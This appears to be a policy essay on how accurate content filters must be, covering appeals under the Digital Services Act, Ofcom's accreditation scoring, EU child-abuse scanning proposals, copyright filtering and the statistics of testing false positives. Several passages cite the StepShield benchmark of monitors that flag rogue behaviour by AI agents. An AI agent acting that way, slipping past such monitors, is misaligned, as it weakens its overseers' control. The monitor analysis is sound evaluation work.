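Human review and appeals rarely made up for a weak filter under American copyright law. Twitter withheld 56,971 tweets after copyright notices in the second half of 2015, according to figures published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. It received 65 counter-notices, or 0.11%, and restored the material in every case. Some users may never have learned of the removal, and others may have been deterred by the counter-notice form, which requires a statement under penalty of perjury and acceptance of an American court's jurisdiction.

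Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, recreated the problem in a laboratory with 148 students in the Netherlands. One student in each pair played a platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Half of the mazes did. Saying yes stood for removing a post. The other student played the post's creator and lost money whenever the platform said yes.

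The platforms paid nothing for a wrongful removal, but each post they wrongly kept raised their risk of losing everything they had earned in that set of five rounds. They soon learned to remove too much. Their error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, when 72% of the errors were wrongful removals.

Creators could pay to complain about a removal, but the platform had to reconsider only a quarter of complaints and almost never reversed a removal. Creators learned to give up, and the share of removals they contested fell from 20% to 12%.

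In other sessions, creators could also pay to go to an external body, and the platform bore the cost if they won.

| Last 15 rounds | No external body | External body |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

Platforms made fewer wrong first decisions, but the drop could be due to chance, and they clearly became more accurate only on easy mazes. Most of the gain came from creators who complained and won, so a right of appeal corrected more mistakes than it prevented. It also moved money from platforms to creators without significantly changing their combined earnings.

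Students solving mazes are doing a very different task from lawyers judging hate speech. The external body was also a computer program that was always right, which makes the result more favourable. Even so, a quarter of the final outcomes were wrong, because the program could correct only the cases that reached it.

### What happens when Europeans appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act is a larger test. It gives users a right to complain to the platform and then to take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, usually for free. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

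Far fewer disputes reach the out-of-court bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the disputed material, so the user won by default. When reviewers could see the material, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the material | Platform overruled |
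|---|---|---|
| Material removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Material left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |

These percentages are not the platforms' error rates, because people are more likely to pursue a dispute when they have a good case, and platforms decided which material to hand over. The reviewers also judged whether a platform had followed its own rules, not whether the material was legal. But the middle row shows that appeals can correct misses as well as false alarms if somebody saw the material and reported it, which is unlikely in a private chat between two offenders.

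Dispute bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found 84.4% of the platforms' decisions unjustified, but that figure includes many cases won by default. Where it examined the legal substance, the figure was 72.1%. TikTok's final handling of the material matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

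Appeals Centre Europe also refuses disputes about copyright or child sexual abuse material, the two subjects on which the EU has gone furthest in requiring or considering filters. Someone wrongly flagged for either must rely on the platform's own appeal process, another dispute body or a court.

As with Content ID, a lack of successful appeals doesn't prove that a detector is accurate. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives Meta's error rate for detecting child abuse material among EU users as 0.12% in 2024. Meta acted on 1.5 million items, users appealed about 76,900, and the company restored about 1,800. The 0.12% is 1,800 divided by 1.5 million, which assumes that every decision nobody appealed was correct. If the appealed items were typical, the error rate would be 2.3%, or about 35,000 items. The true rate may well be closer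 to 0.12%, since people wrongly accused of something so serious have good reason to appeal, but shame or fear of drawing more attention could also stop them from appealing.

### Too late to matter

Appeals reduce the harm from wrong flags by the product of three shares: the share of wrong flags that people contest, the share of those that the appeal corrects, and the share of the harm that a correction undoes. The percentages below are invented.

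| Wrong decision | Contested | Corrected | Harm undone by a correction | Total harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removes a holiday video | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| Platform removes a video of today's protest | 50% | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Platform reports an innocent user to the police | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

If only 1% of wronged users complained, even the figure for holiday videos would fall below 1%.

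News loses its audience quickly. If the number of people who want to watch a video halves every day, a video that a platform removes immediately and restores a week later loses more than 99% of its viewers. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and an election campaign may be over by then. Balkinization's *Why there is no due process online* (2019) applies the maxim that justice delayed is justice denied. It recommends charging platforms a small fee for each wrongful removal, to give them a reason to avoid such mistakes. Fiala and Husovec's results offer only limited support for this, since the threat of a penalty clearly improved first decisions only in easy cases.

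Once a platform has mistakenly reported someone to the police, it can no longer undo the mistake. It can restore the account and apologise, but it can't make investigators forget a name or make up for the weeks that someone spent without their phone. The person may not know about the report until officers arrive, because warning a real offender would give them time to destroy evidence. In North Rhine-Westphalia, prosecutors caught the mistakes before opening investigations. This spared the account holders further harm, but the platforms had already passed on their details, and checking the reports took up prosecutors' time.

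### Which errors can a reviewer fix?

Human review works best when reviewers can recognise a false flag quickly, have few enough items to read them all, and decide before anything irreversible happens. Google's matching of known abuse images comes close to meeting these conditions. According to the European Commission, Google's software flagged 1,834 items from EU users in 2024, and human reviewers rejected ten of them. Checking so few items takes little work, and each rejection may save someone from being wrongly reported to the police.

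Reviewers have more to do when software has to judge new material. At Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators took no action on 20% of automatic flags for grooming and new abuse material in 2023, and 13% in 2024. Rejecting that share is manageable, but in the billion-message example reviewers would have to reject more than 99.9% of flags.

A detector with a high false positive rate can also be useful if a person was going to search the material anyway. North Rhine-Westphalia's cybercrime prosecutors have tested research software on files that police had already seized from suspects. It wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of harmless images, including pictures of flowers, because the developers had set it to miss as little as possible. On a computer with 100,000 harmless pictures, an investigator would have to dismiss about 6,000 instead of all of them. Scanning everyone's private messages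 with the same error rate would produce more flags than any police force could review.

Reviewers can find what the detector missed only if they also check some unflagged items. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose what a person should read. The person checks every decision in which the software's confidence is below a threshold, and a small random sample of the rest. Whenever the person finds an error in the random sample, the threshold rises and the person checks more. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape human review close to a chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are poor.

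The method assumes that the person is always right, but Anthropic's testers were sometimes wrong. Its guarantee also depends on having many errors to learn from. With a 5% random sample and a typical small adjustment after each error (a step size of 0.05), the formula guarantees a result within four percentage points of the limit after 1,000 errors, but only within 40 points after 100 errors, which is almost no guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues suggest a different measure of error for such cases.

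Reviewers have to sample many messages to find rare harms, whichever measure they use. The detector in the billion-message example misses 100 harmful messages. A random check of 5% of the unflagged messages would mean reading about 50 million private messages to find five of them.

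## How accurate must a filter be under existing law?

UK and EU lawmakers have set accuracy requirements for filters but no maximum error rate. Under the UK's rules, assessors grade the evidence that a detector works. The EU's proposed regulation on child sexual abuse would require companies to limit errors as far as possible. EU copyright law prohibits filters from blocking lawful uploads, although no filter can avoid this entirely.

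### Britain grades the evidence

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use detection technology if Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. The order can cover terrorism content shared publicly, and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content shared publicly or privately. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government published on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*. Until then, Ofcom had no standard to judge technology against, so it couldn't use this power.

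The scoring rules described here come from Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the draft that accompanied its advice in May. According to the government's notice, the standards follow that advice, and the notice mentions no changes to it.

Under the draft, developers apply for approval by answering questions about 16 objectives and submitting evidence for each answer. An assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and no points if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The points then become scores out of 100.

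| What the assessor scores | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Evidence on performance metrics, such as error rates | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of four groups of objectives: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability | 60 |
| Weighted average of the four groups | 60 |

The last requirement has no effect. If every group scores at least 60, their average must also be at least 60, whatever the weights.

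Ofcom has published five sample questions for the performance objective. They cover overall error rates, difficult cases, changes over time, the quality of the input, and how the detector handles uncertainty. Full marks on four questions and zero on the fifth would give 20 points out of 25, or exactly 80%, so on paper a developer could pass with no marks for overall error rates. In practice, a developer who hadn't measured them would struggle with the other questions too, and full marks on three questions with one point on each of the other two would give only 68%. Ofcom may also set different questions.

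The false positive rate is the only metric that every developer must report, but the draft sets no limit on it. Developers must also show that the technology can detect the harmful material, so a program that never flags anything would fail. For full marks on overall performance, a developer needs independently verified results from large and varied tests, with false positives broken down by factors such as content type and language. The detector in the billion-message example, with its false positive rate of 0.1%, could meet all of these conditions and still wrongly flag a million messages.

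It makes sense to leave out a limit at this stage because the acceptable false positive rate depends on the base rate and on what a flag triggers, and an assessor judging a product knows neither. A limit low enough for private messages could exclude a detector that would do net good on a public forum full of terrorist propaganda. Ofcom says that its approval of a technology doesn't mean it will consider the technology proportionate for a particular service. The number of false alarms should matter most in that separate decision.

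### Why an audit instead of a test?

In its December 2024 consultation, Ofcom proposed to audit every technology and then possibly have independent testers measure the performance of those that passed. By May 2026, it preferred the audit and had rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

An audit avoids the hardest part of a test, finding the material. Ofcom had explained that testers would need to collect both illegal and harmless items, keep the collection up to date, and reduce the risk that developers had already trained on it. Very few organisations may lawfully hold child abuse images.

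Harmless images are easier to obtain than abuse images, but a test may need far more of them. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless image in a million, a tester would have to run it on about three million harmless images without a single false flag. By contrast, 1,000 abuse images are enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about two percentage points.

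The main weakness of an audit is that the developer can choose which tests to submit. This can matter a great deal, since speech detectors that did well in laboratory tests failed on clips from social media. Ofcom partly addresses this in its sample questions by reserving full marks for detectors that perform consistently on material unlike their training data, and by asking for independent confirmation. But the developer would still arrange that confirmation, whereas a regulator running its own test would test competing products on the same material.

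### The EU's single sentence on reliability

The European Commission's May 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse would let authorities order a service to search for known abuse images, new abuse images, or grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them. The technology would have to be "sufficiently reliable", which the proposal defines as limiting detection errors "to the maximum extent possible".

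As Wilde points out, the same sentence applies to all three tasks. The proposal treats them differently in other ways, such as making an order to search for grooming expire sooner than an order to search for known images. But those differences reflect how intrusive each search is, not how well anyone can measure its errors.

The sentence also does not set a detection threshold. Suppose a company's detector has two settings. The strict one misses 40% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. The sensitive one misses 10% and wrongly flags one in 1,000. The company could defend either setting as limiting errors as far as possible, because the strict one raises fewer false alarms and the sensitive one misses fewer abuse images.

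Even a very poor detector could meet the standard if nobody had built a better one. The EU's rule that marks on AI-generated content must be reliable as far as is technically feasible has the same weakness. A company could comply with either by using the best tool available, even if that tool isn't good enough to use.

### Known images

Wilde mainly objects that the sentence demands something companies can do for known images but not for new ones. Software finds known images much as Content ID finds songs, by comparing each image's fingerprint with a shared list of fingerprints from images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. NCMEC, the American clearing house for abuse reports, has shared more than nine million of these fingerprints. A tester can measure the software's errors by mixing listed images with harmless ones and counting the wrong answers.

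The published figures are poor even here. According to Wilde, independent researchers have no access to the operational databases, so they test matching tools on substitutes. Companies often quote a rate of one false positive in a trillion, but nobody has published the method behind it. Confirming that rate by experiment would take about three trillion harmless images, so the figure must depend at least partly on theory.

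The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. If the software wrongly flags one harmless image in a trillion, a scan of a billion images would almost certainly produce no false matches. But the figure might mean one mistake in a trillion *comparisons* between an image and an entry on the list. Checking a billion images against nine million entries takes nine quadrillion comparisons, which at that rate would produce about 9,000 false matches. That would still be excellent for a billion images, but a law that required companies to report an error rate would have to specify whether it meant errors per image or per comparison.

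### New images

A detector of new images has to judge the content of each image. The Commission's proposal would check the detector's reliability by regularly measuring false positives and false negatives on representative samples. Wilde objects that nobody can assemble a representative sample of images that have not been identified.

The argument draws on work about species that a survey has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on ideas from Alan Turing. Suppose biologists record 10,000 animals, and 500 of them are each the only example of their species in the survey. Good's method estimates that about 500 in 10,000, or 5%, of the animals in the area belong to species the biologists haven't seen. It can't show what those species look like. It also assumes that the population stays the same, but people who share abuse images change their behaviour to avoid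 detection.

Developers normally estimate errors on unfamiliar material by keeping some examples out of training and using them only for testing. To test a detector for abuse images, a tester could use images that police discovered after its training ended. The police would know what the images showed, but they would be new to the detector.

How well this answers Wilde depends on which error the tester wants to measure. The false positive rate concerns harmless images, which are plentiful. In the billion-message example, reviewers who checked a random 1,000 of the roughly one million flagged messages would find that almost all were harmless. They could then use the total number of flags to estimate a false positive rate of about 0.1%, without knowing anything about the harmful messages the detector missed.

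They could also estimate the break-even ratio by counting the correct and false flags. A sample of 1,000 flags would contain only about one correct flag, so they would need to check more than that. The estimate would also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and some images are hard to judge, such as those of a person who could be 17 or 19.

But a company must scan private messages before it can check the flags they produce, and Wilde's point is about what anyone can establish *beforehand*. A developer could first test the filter on public posts or volunteers' photos. That would give a rough estimate, which could be too low if people share more pictures of their children in the bath privately than publicly.

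The miss rate is much harder to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 new abuse images are circulating and police eventually find 400 of them. A detector tested on those 400 catches 90%. If it would catch only half of the other 600, because they come from offenders who are better at hiding, its true detection rate is 66%. If it would catch none of the 600, the rate is 36%, and if it would catch all of them, 96%. The test result is 90% in all three cases, and in reality nobody would know how many other images there were.

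The problem gets worse if police found many of the 400 images because similar detectors had flagged them, since the test would then consist largely of images that such detectors recognise well. Even a fair test goes out of date, as tests of AI-image detectors have.

Wilde is therefore right that nobody can establish the miss rate for new images in advance. But the claim that no meaningful error rate exists for them is too strong, because companies can estimate false positives before they start scanning and measure them much more accurately afterwards. Detecting grooming is similar to detecting new images because there is no list of known conversations to match. Reasonable people may also disagree about when a friendly conversation becomes grooming.

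### The case for scanning anyway

Supporters of scanning worry most about delay. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and works to have them removed, told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless the EU agreed on the permanent law without delay (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Ireland holds the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, until the end of December.

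Supporters can also argue that new images, which are the hardest to detect, are the most valuable to find. Matching known images stops copies from spreading, which matters to victims who know that strangers are still sharing pictures of their abuse. But it can't lead the police to a child whose abuse nobody has discovered yet, as a new image may.

If such a discovery is worth 100 times as much as blocking another copy of a known image, it can justify 100 times as many false alarms. So a detector of new images could do more good than a matching tool even with far lower precision. But this works only if the police reach the report in time to help the child, and German prosecutors who handle these cases are already at capacity.

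### Where the EU's scanning laws stand

EU privacy rules generally prevent messaging companies from scanning private messages, so voluntary scanning requires an exemption. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted on extending a temporary exemption, which lapsed in early April. Members first rejected the automated assessment of unknown photos and texts by one vote. The amended proposal then failed to win a majority, according to Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament and prominent opponent of scanning, whose account appears in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

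In June, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, asked national governments to revive the law by approving a bill that Parliament had repeatedly rejected, according to a Politico report that Tsai quotes. The bill passed in July through what *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) calls "Byzantine-like procedures". The new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, lasts until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

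The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Council removed compulsory detection from its version in November 2025, but asked the Commission to reassess within three years whether such detection is necessary and feasible. The main positions this autumn appear in Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, and in the Council presidency's report on the September talks, which Alexandersson (2026) summarises in *Chat Control 2*.

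| | European Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Whose private messages services could scan | Suspects' | Any user's |
| Who decides | A judge, whose order the service must obey | The company |
| What detectors could look for | Known images | Known images, new images and grooming |

The Parliament's version would limit searches to suspects, which would raise the base rate, and to known images, which would avoid most of the measurement problem. The Council's version would keep all three tasks and apply them to everyone, so it depends much more on the detectors' accuracy.

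Negotiating positions changed again just before the final talks. A leaked document published on 1 December showed that the Irish presidency wanted to drop the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Reuter reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow companies to scan messages on a user's device before encryption. Negotiators were also discussing a deal combining voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Critics replied that adding compulsory searches to mass scanning was not a compromise.

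Government representatives were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU the day before to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The representatives met as planned, but Reuter, in an article published that afternoon, did not report the result of the vote and called it far from certain that negotiators would finish at the next talks, on 8 December.

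### Copyright law and the problem of zero errors

Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive requires platforms to make only "best efforts" to keep out infringing works. But their work with rightsholders must not make lawful uploads unavailable, and the article does not limit this second duty to best efforts.

Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a violation of freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided in April 2022, the court accepted that the largest platforms can't comply without automatic filters and that using them restricts what people can say. It upheld the duty because the article imposing it contains enough safeguards.

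The most important safeguard is the protection of lawful uploads, which the court treated as a result that platforms must achieve. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require platforms to block an upload if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know that it was unlawful. This limits compulsory filtering to fairly clear cases and lets more infringing uploads through, which moves platforms towards the bottom left of the ROC curve.

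Taken literally, a duty never to block lawful material would outlaw every filter, because every filter makes mistakes. In his July 2021 opinion, Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, wrote that a negligible number of false positives would be acceptable, but that the error rate should be as low as possible. He thought platforms should not filter a type of work if current technology would produce a significant false positive rate for it. He also thought a right to complain afterwards was not enough on its own to protect lawful uploads.

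An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the court, and the judgment gives no error rate. "Negligible" and "significant" aren't defined numerically either. But the Advocate General's idea of judging each type of work separately is useful, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular type. For example, uploaders overturn only a tiny share of YouTube's Content ID claims, yet in one audit the system wrongly claimed nearly half of the freely licensed classical recordings. If a platform blocked videos based on such matches, the Advocate General's reasoning would rule out the filter for classical music, however well it worked on pop songs.

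### Germany's 15-second rule

Germany tried to protect lawful uploads with rules that software can check. Its 2021 law on platforms' copyright liability presumes that an upload is lawful if it contains less than half of someone else's work, combines the extract with other material, and uses no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of an image. The use must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income. The "less than half" condition doesn't apply to images.

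If an upload meets the conditions, the platform generally has to leave it online until the platform has decided a complaint about it. The platform isn't liable for the upload in the meantime. This removes much of the one-sided liability that leads companies to block too much. For longer extracts, users can get the same protection by declaring that their use is lawful, for example as a quotation or parody, if the upload meets the first two conditions.

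Matching software can measure how many seconds of a song a video contains, even though it can't recognise fair criticism. So a critic who plays ten seconds of a song while discussing it would normally not be blocked automatically. Some infringing clips would stay up too. Suppose that 70% of the clips that qualify for the presumption are lawful. For every 100 of them, the presumption prevents 70 wrongful blocks and leaves 30 infringing clips online during the complaint process. The presumption is worthwhile unless leaving an infringing clip up for that long does more than 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a lawful one.

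The ratio could well be higher for some clips, because the most valuable part of a football match may be a ten-second goal. German law allows for such cases by letting a trusted rightsholder have an upload blocked during the dispute if a person has checked the upload and it would seriously harm the work's commercial value.

The presumption protects people who borrow a little from someone else's work, but it does little about mistakes in the reference database. If a pianist uploads her own recording of a whole Bach suite and the software wrongly matches it to a commercial recording, the presumption does not protect her, because the apparent match is far longer than 15 seconds and covers more than half of the work.

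### Published error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish information about how accurate their filters are, but does not set a minimum accuracy. Online services other than small businesses must report at least once a year on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error". Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

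The breakdown by language can reveal problems that don't show up in the overall error rate. Suppose a platform makes ten million automated removals, 2% of them wrong. If 10,000 of the removals are of posts in Maltese and 30% of those are wrong, then 3,000 Maltese posts have been wrongly removed, but they account for only 0.03 percentage points of the overall rate.

But the act doesn't define an error rate, so companies can report whatever figure they find convenient. Meta's reports, for example, have used the share of automated removals that the company later reversed. That share is closer to precision than to a false positive rate, and it leaves out the violating content that filters miss. A platform could also lower it by making appeals harder.

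Companies' published figures on scanning for child abuse illustrate the problem. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, while Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of automatic flags. These figures are not directly comparable, because Meta counted only the mistakes it corrected after users appealed, while Yubo's figure reflects what its staff found during review. Yubo's figure also covered grooming and new images, which are harder to detect than known images.

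Alexandersson reports that companies that scan under the temporary exemption will have to publish more data from 1 February 2027, including the number of matches, error rates and false positives. The Commission's evaluation of the exemption is due in February 2028, about two months before the exemption expires. If companies keep measuring errors in different ways until then, lawmakers will have to decide whether to renew the exemption without knowing which detectors work best.

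## How should a law set acceptable error rates?

A law should state how many false alarms are acceptable for each harmful item caught. A regulator should then use that ratio to set a maximum false positive rate for each kind of service, based on how common the harm is there.

### One detector under five rules

Suppose three services each check a million items a month with a detector that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The services differ only in how common the harm is. The lower rows of the table show whether the detector would satisfy five possible rules, whose limits are invented.

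| | 1 in 10 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in a million harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 90,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Harmless items flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% | 0.009% |
| Cap: at most 1% of harmless items flagged | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Detection floor: at least 90% of harmful items caught | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Precision floor: at least 10% of flags correct | Pass | Fail | Fail |
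| Cost ratio: at most 100 false alarms per catch | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Total limit: at most 5,000 false alarms a month | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A cap on false positives protects innocent people, and testers can check it using only harmless items. Jabarian and Imas used such caps to compare text detectors. But the detector meets the 1% cap in all three services, even where almost every flag is wrong. A company can also meet a cap by flagging nothing. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which proposes standards for detecting AI use in academic publishing, calls such a detector "safe and useless". A company can also lower its false positive rate by scanning more harmless items. If a service wrongly flags 10,000 of a million harmless photos and then starts scanning nine million automatic notifications as well, its rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but it still flags the same 10,000 photos.

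A minimum detection rate addresses the harm directly, but a company can meet it by flagging nearly everything. One agent monitor in *StepShield* (2026) caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. It would meet a minimum of 85%, although a program that flagged 86% of all behaviour at random would catch just as much.

A precision floor rules out the detector where harm is very rare. It also helps investigators judge how far to trust a flag. But the 10% floor in the table also rules out the filter where one item in 1,000 is harmful, even though anyone who would accept 100 false alarms per catch would think it does net good there. A company could also evade the floor by adding easy catches. If this service also removed 100,000 copies of a well-known spam advert, its precision would rise from 8% to 91% with the same 9,990 false alarms.

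The cost-ratio rule writes the break-even condition into law. Leaving out running costs, accepting 100 false alarms for each harmful item caught means requiring a precision of about 1%. The ratio also determines the best threshold, so a regulator can object to a setting that breaks even but does less good than another. The rule's weak point is that it depends on the base rate. At a ratio of 100, this detector breaks even if at least one item in about 9,000 is harmful, so a company that wanted to run it could claim that one in 5,000 is.

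A limit on total false alarms is the only one of the five rules that keeps the number of wrongly flagged items from growing with traffic. But it forbids the filter even on the service where it catches 90,000 harmful items a month. A service with a tenth of the traffic would meet the limit, even if harm was so rare that the filter caught about one harmful item a year and wrongly flagged 12,000 others. A company could also comply by switching the filter off when it reached the limit, around the middle of each month, and offenders would learn to wait until it was off.

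### Turning a cost ratio into a cap

A law could combine a cap with a minimum detection rate, which would rule out filters that flag nothing or flag everything. The detector in the table would still meet both requirements where one item in a million is harmful.

Sometimes no detector can meet the limits on both false positives and false negatives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025. At thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of the original abstracts and 80% of those that an AI had lightly edited. Some of the originals may also have contained AI text. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged about half of the lightly edited abstracts and missed 38% of all AI rewrites. For a university that allows light AI editing, no threshold would keep every kind of error low.

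*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains why a detector may have to wrongly flag many students, however well its developers build it. Suppose 10% of students write so much like an AI that any detector's flag rate for AI text can be at most five percentage points higher than its flag rate for their work. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students, or at least 7.5% of all students. The 10% is an assumption, and real figures may be much lower for newer detectors.

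If no detector can meet both limits, the law shouldn't require one. Otherwise companies will break whichever limit carries the smaller penalty.

A cost ratio avoids picking two percentages out of the air. Rearranging the break-even condition gives the highest tolerable false positive rate:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{b\,d}{1-b}\times\frac{B}{C}$$

Suppose catching one harmful item is worth 100 false alarms, and the detector catches 90% of harmful items. The cap on the false alarm rate is then 9% if one item in 1,000 is harmful, and 0.009% if one in a million is. If one in ten is harmful, the formula gives a cap above 100%, because even flagging everything would do more good than harm.

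These are break-even figures, so the regulator should set the cap lower. It should estimate the base rate itself and state whether the cap applies to each item or each person. In the study by Isley and colleagues, for example, a false positive rate of 0.3% per essay meant a rate of 1.4% per applicant. A separate limit on total flags can keep the workload within what reviewers can handle.

### How many items does a test need?

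To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of harmless items, a tester has to run it on about 30,000 of them with no false flags. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.01% correctly passes each harmless item with probability 0.9999, so its chance of passing all 30,000 is 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup>, or just under 5%. In general, after *n* harmless items with no false flags, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is roughly three divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes only about 300 items.

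A test this small often fails good detectors. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.005%, half the limit, would wrongly flag at least one of the 30,000 items 78% of the time, and so fail. A test on 195,000 items that allowed up to 12 false flags would pass this detector about 80% of the time, and would be just as likely as the smaller test to fail a detector at the limit.

The items also have to be independent and new to the detector. A tester learns much less from 30,000 frames taken from 300 videos than from 30,000 unrelated pictures. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) reports false positive rates on 5,000 unwatermarked texts, but the search for a configuration had already used feedback from those texts, so the paper warns that its confidence intervals are not guarantees. When Ofcom was considering independent tests, it suggested further testing on material collected after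 a developer submitted its technology.

### What a passing result can hide

Harmful test items are scarce. If one item in a million is harmful, a random sample would need a billion items to include about 1,000 harmful ones. Testers therefore use a higher proportion of harmful material than a service would normally carry, as Ofcom expected to do.

This doesn't distort the detection rate or the false positive rate if the examples are typical, but it makes precision meaningless for real use. Ofcom included precision in its list of possible measures, so Ofcom would have had to recalculate it for each service.

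*StepShield* has the same problem. It reports that 60% of its best monitor's alerts would be correct at "realistic base rates", but 8.1% of the cases in its test were rogue. If only one case in 1,000 were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct.

Ofcom also wanted extra "near-neighbours", which are harmless items that resemble the illegal ones, such as adult pornography in a test for child abuse material. They reveal mistakes that a random sample might miss, but adding them inflates the test's overall false positive rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of near-neighbours and 0.001% of other harmless items. Its false positive rate is 0.5% in a test where half of the harmless items are near-neighbours, but only 0.002% on a service where one in 1,000 harmless items is a near-neighbour. Testers should measure the false positive rate for each kind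 separately, then weight the rates by how common each kind is on the service.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. deVadoss gives an example in which a system is allowed to fail in at most 5% of cases. It fails in 2% of most people's cases but 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total. An audit of 400 random cases would include only about four from that group, and the system would pass the audit 85% of the time.

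If a system treats a group acceptably, auditors need 312 of that group's cases to have an 80% chance of confirming it. They would have to audit 31,200 randomly sampled cases to find that many. Sampling the group directly would require far fewer, if auditors can tell which cases belong to it.

*NormDetect* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written web text, does something similar. It divides 7,521 human documents by source and marks any source where the false positive rate could plausibly exceed 1%. At one setting, the upper bound for Reddit was 1.05%. The true rate may still have been below 1%, but the sample was too small to rule out a higher one.

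Results also go out of date as detectors, users and offenders change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends documenting the tolerated range for both kinds of error, then recalibrating monitors on a regular schedule and after every major change to the system.

### Separating the value judgment from the test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority decide what failure rate is tolerable and under what conditions the system has to work, and that statisticians then test whether the system stays within that limit. They reason that engineers can measure a failure rate but cannot determine by measurement what rate society should accept. Aviation rules, for example, allow a critical function to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Governments also accept some deaths in exchange for mobility when they set speed limits, though nobody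 states the number.

The proposed test starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the system gives to a wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to those scores, sometimes after transforming them, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest. It then averages the estimates across many inputs and adds a margin of error.

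On aviation networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But this is little evidence that the method can confirm a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, is a proof of concept, and they report no test of a real product.

The sample size needed for a small margin of error is a practical obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that does not depend on how rare the failures are. A margin of 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 150 million sampled inputs, compared with 30,000 error-free items in the simple test. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than two quintillion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative and that the bell curve often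 fits language models badly. The test also covers only accidental variation, not the deliberate evasion that people can be expected to attempt against any filter for illegal material.

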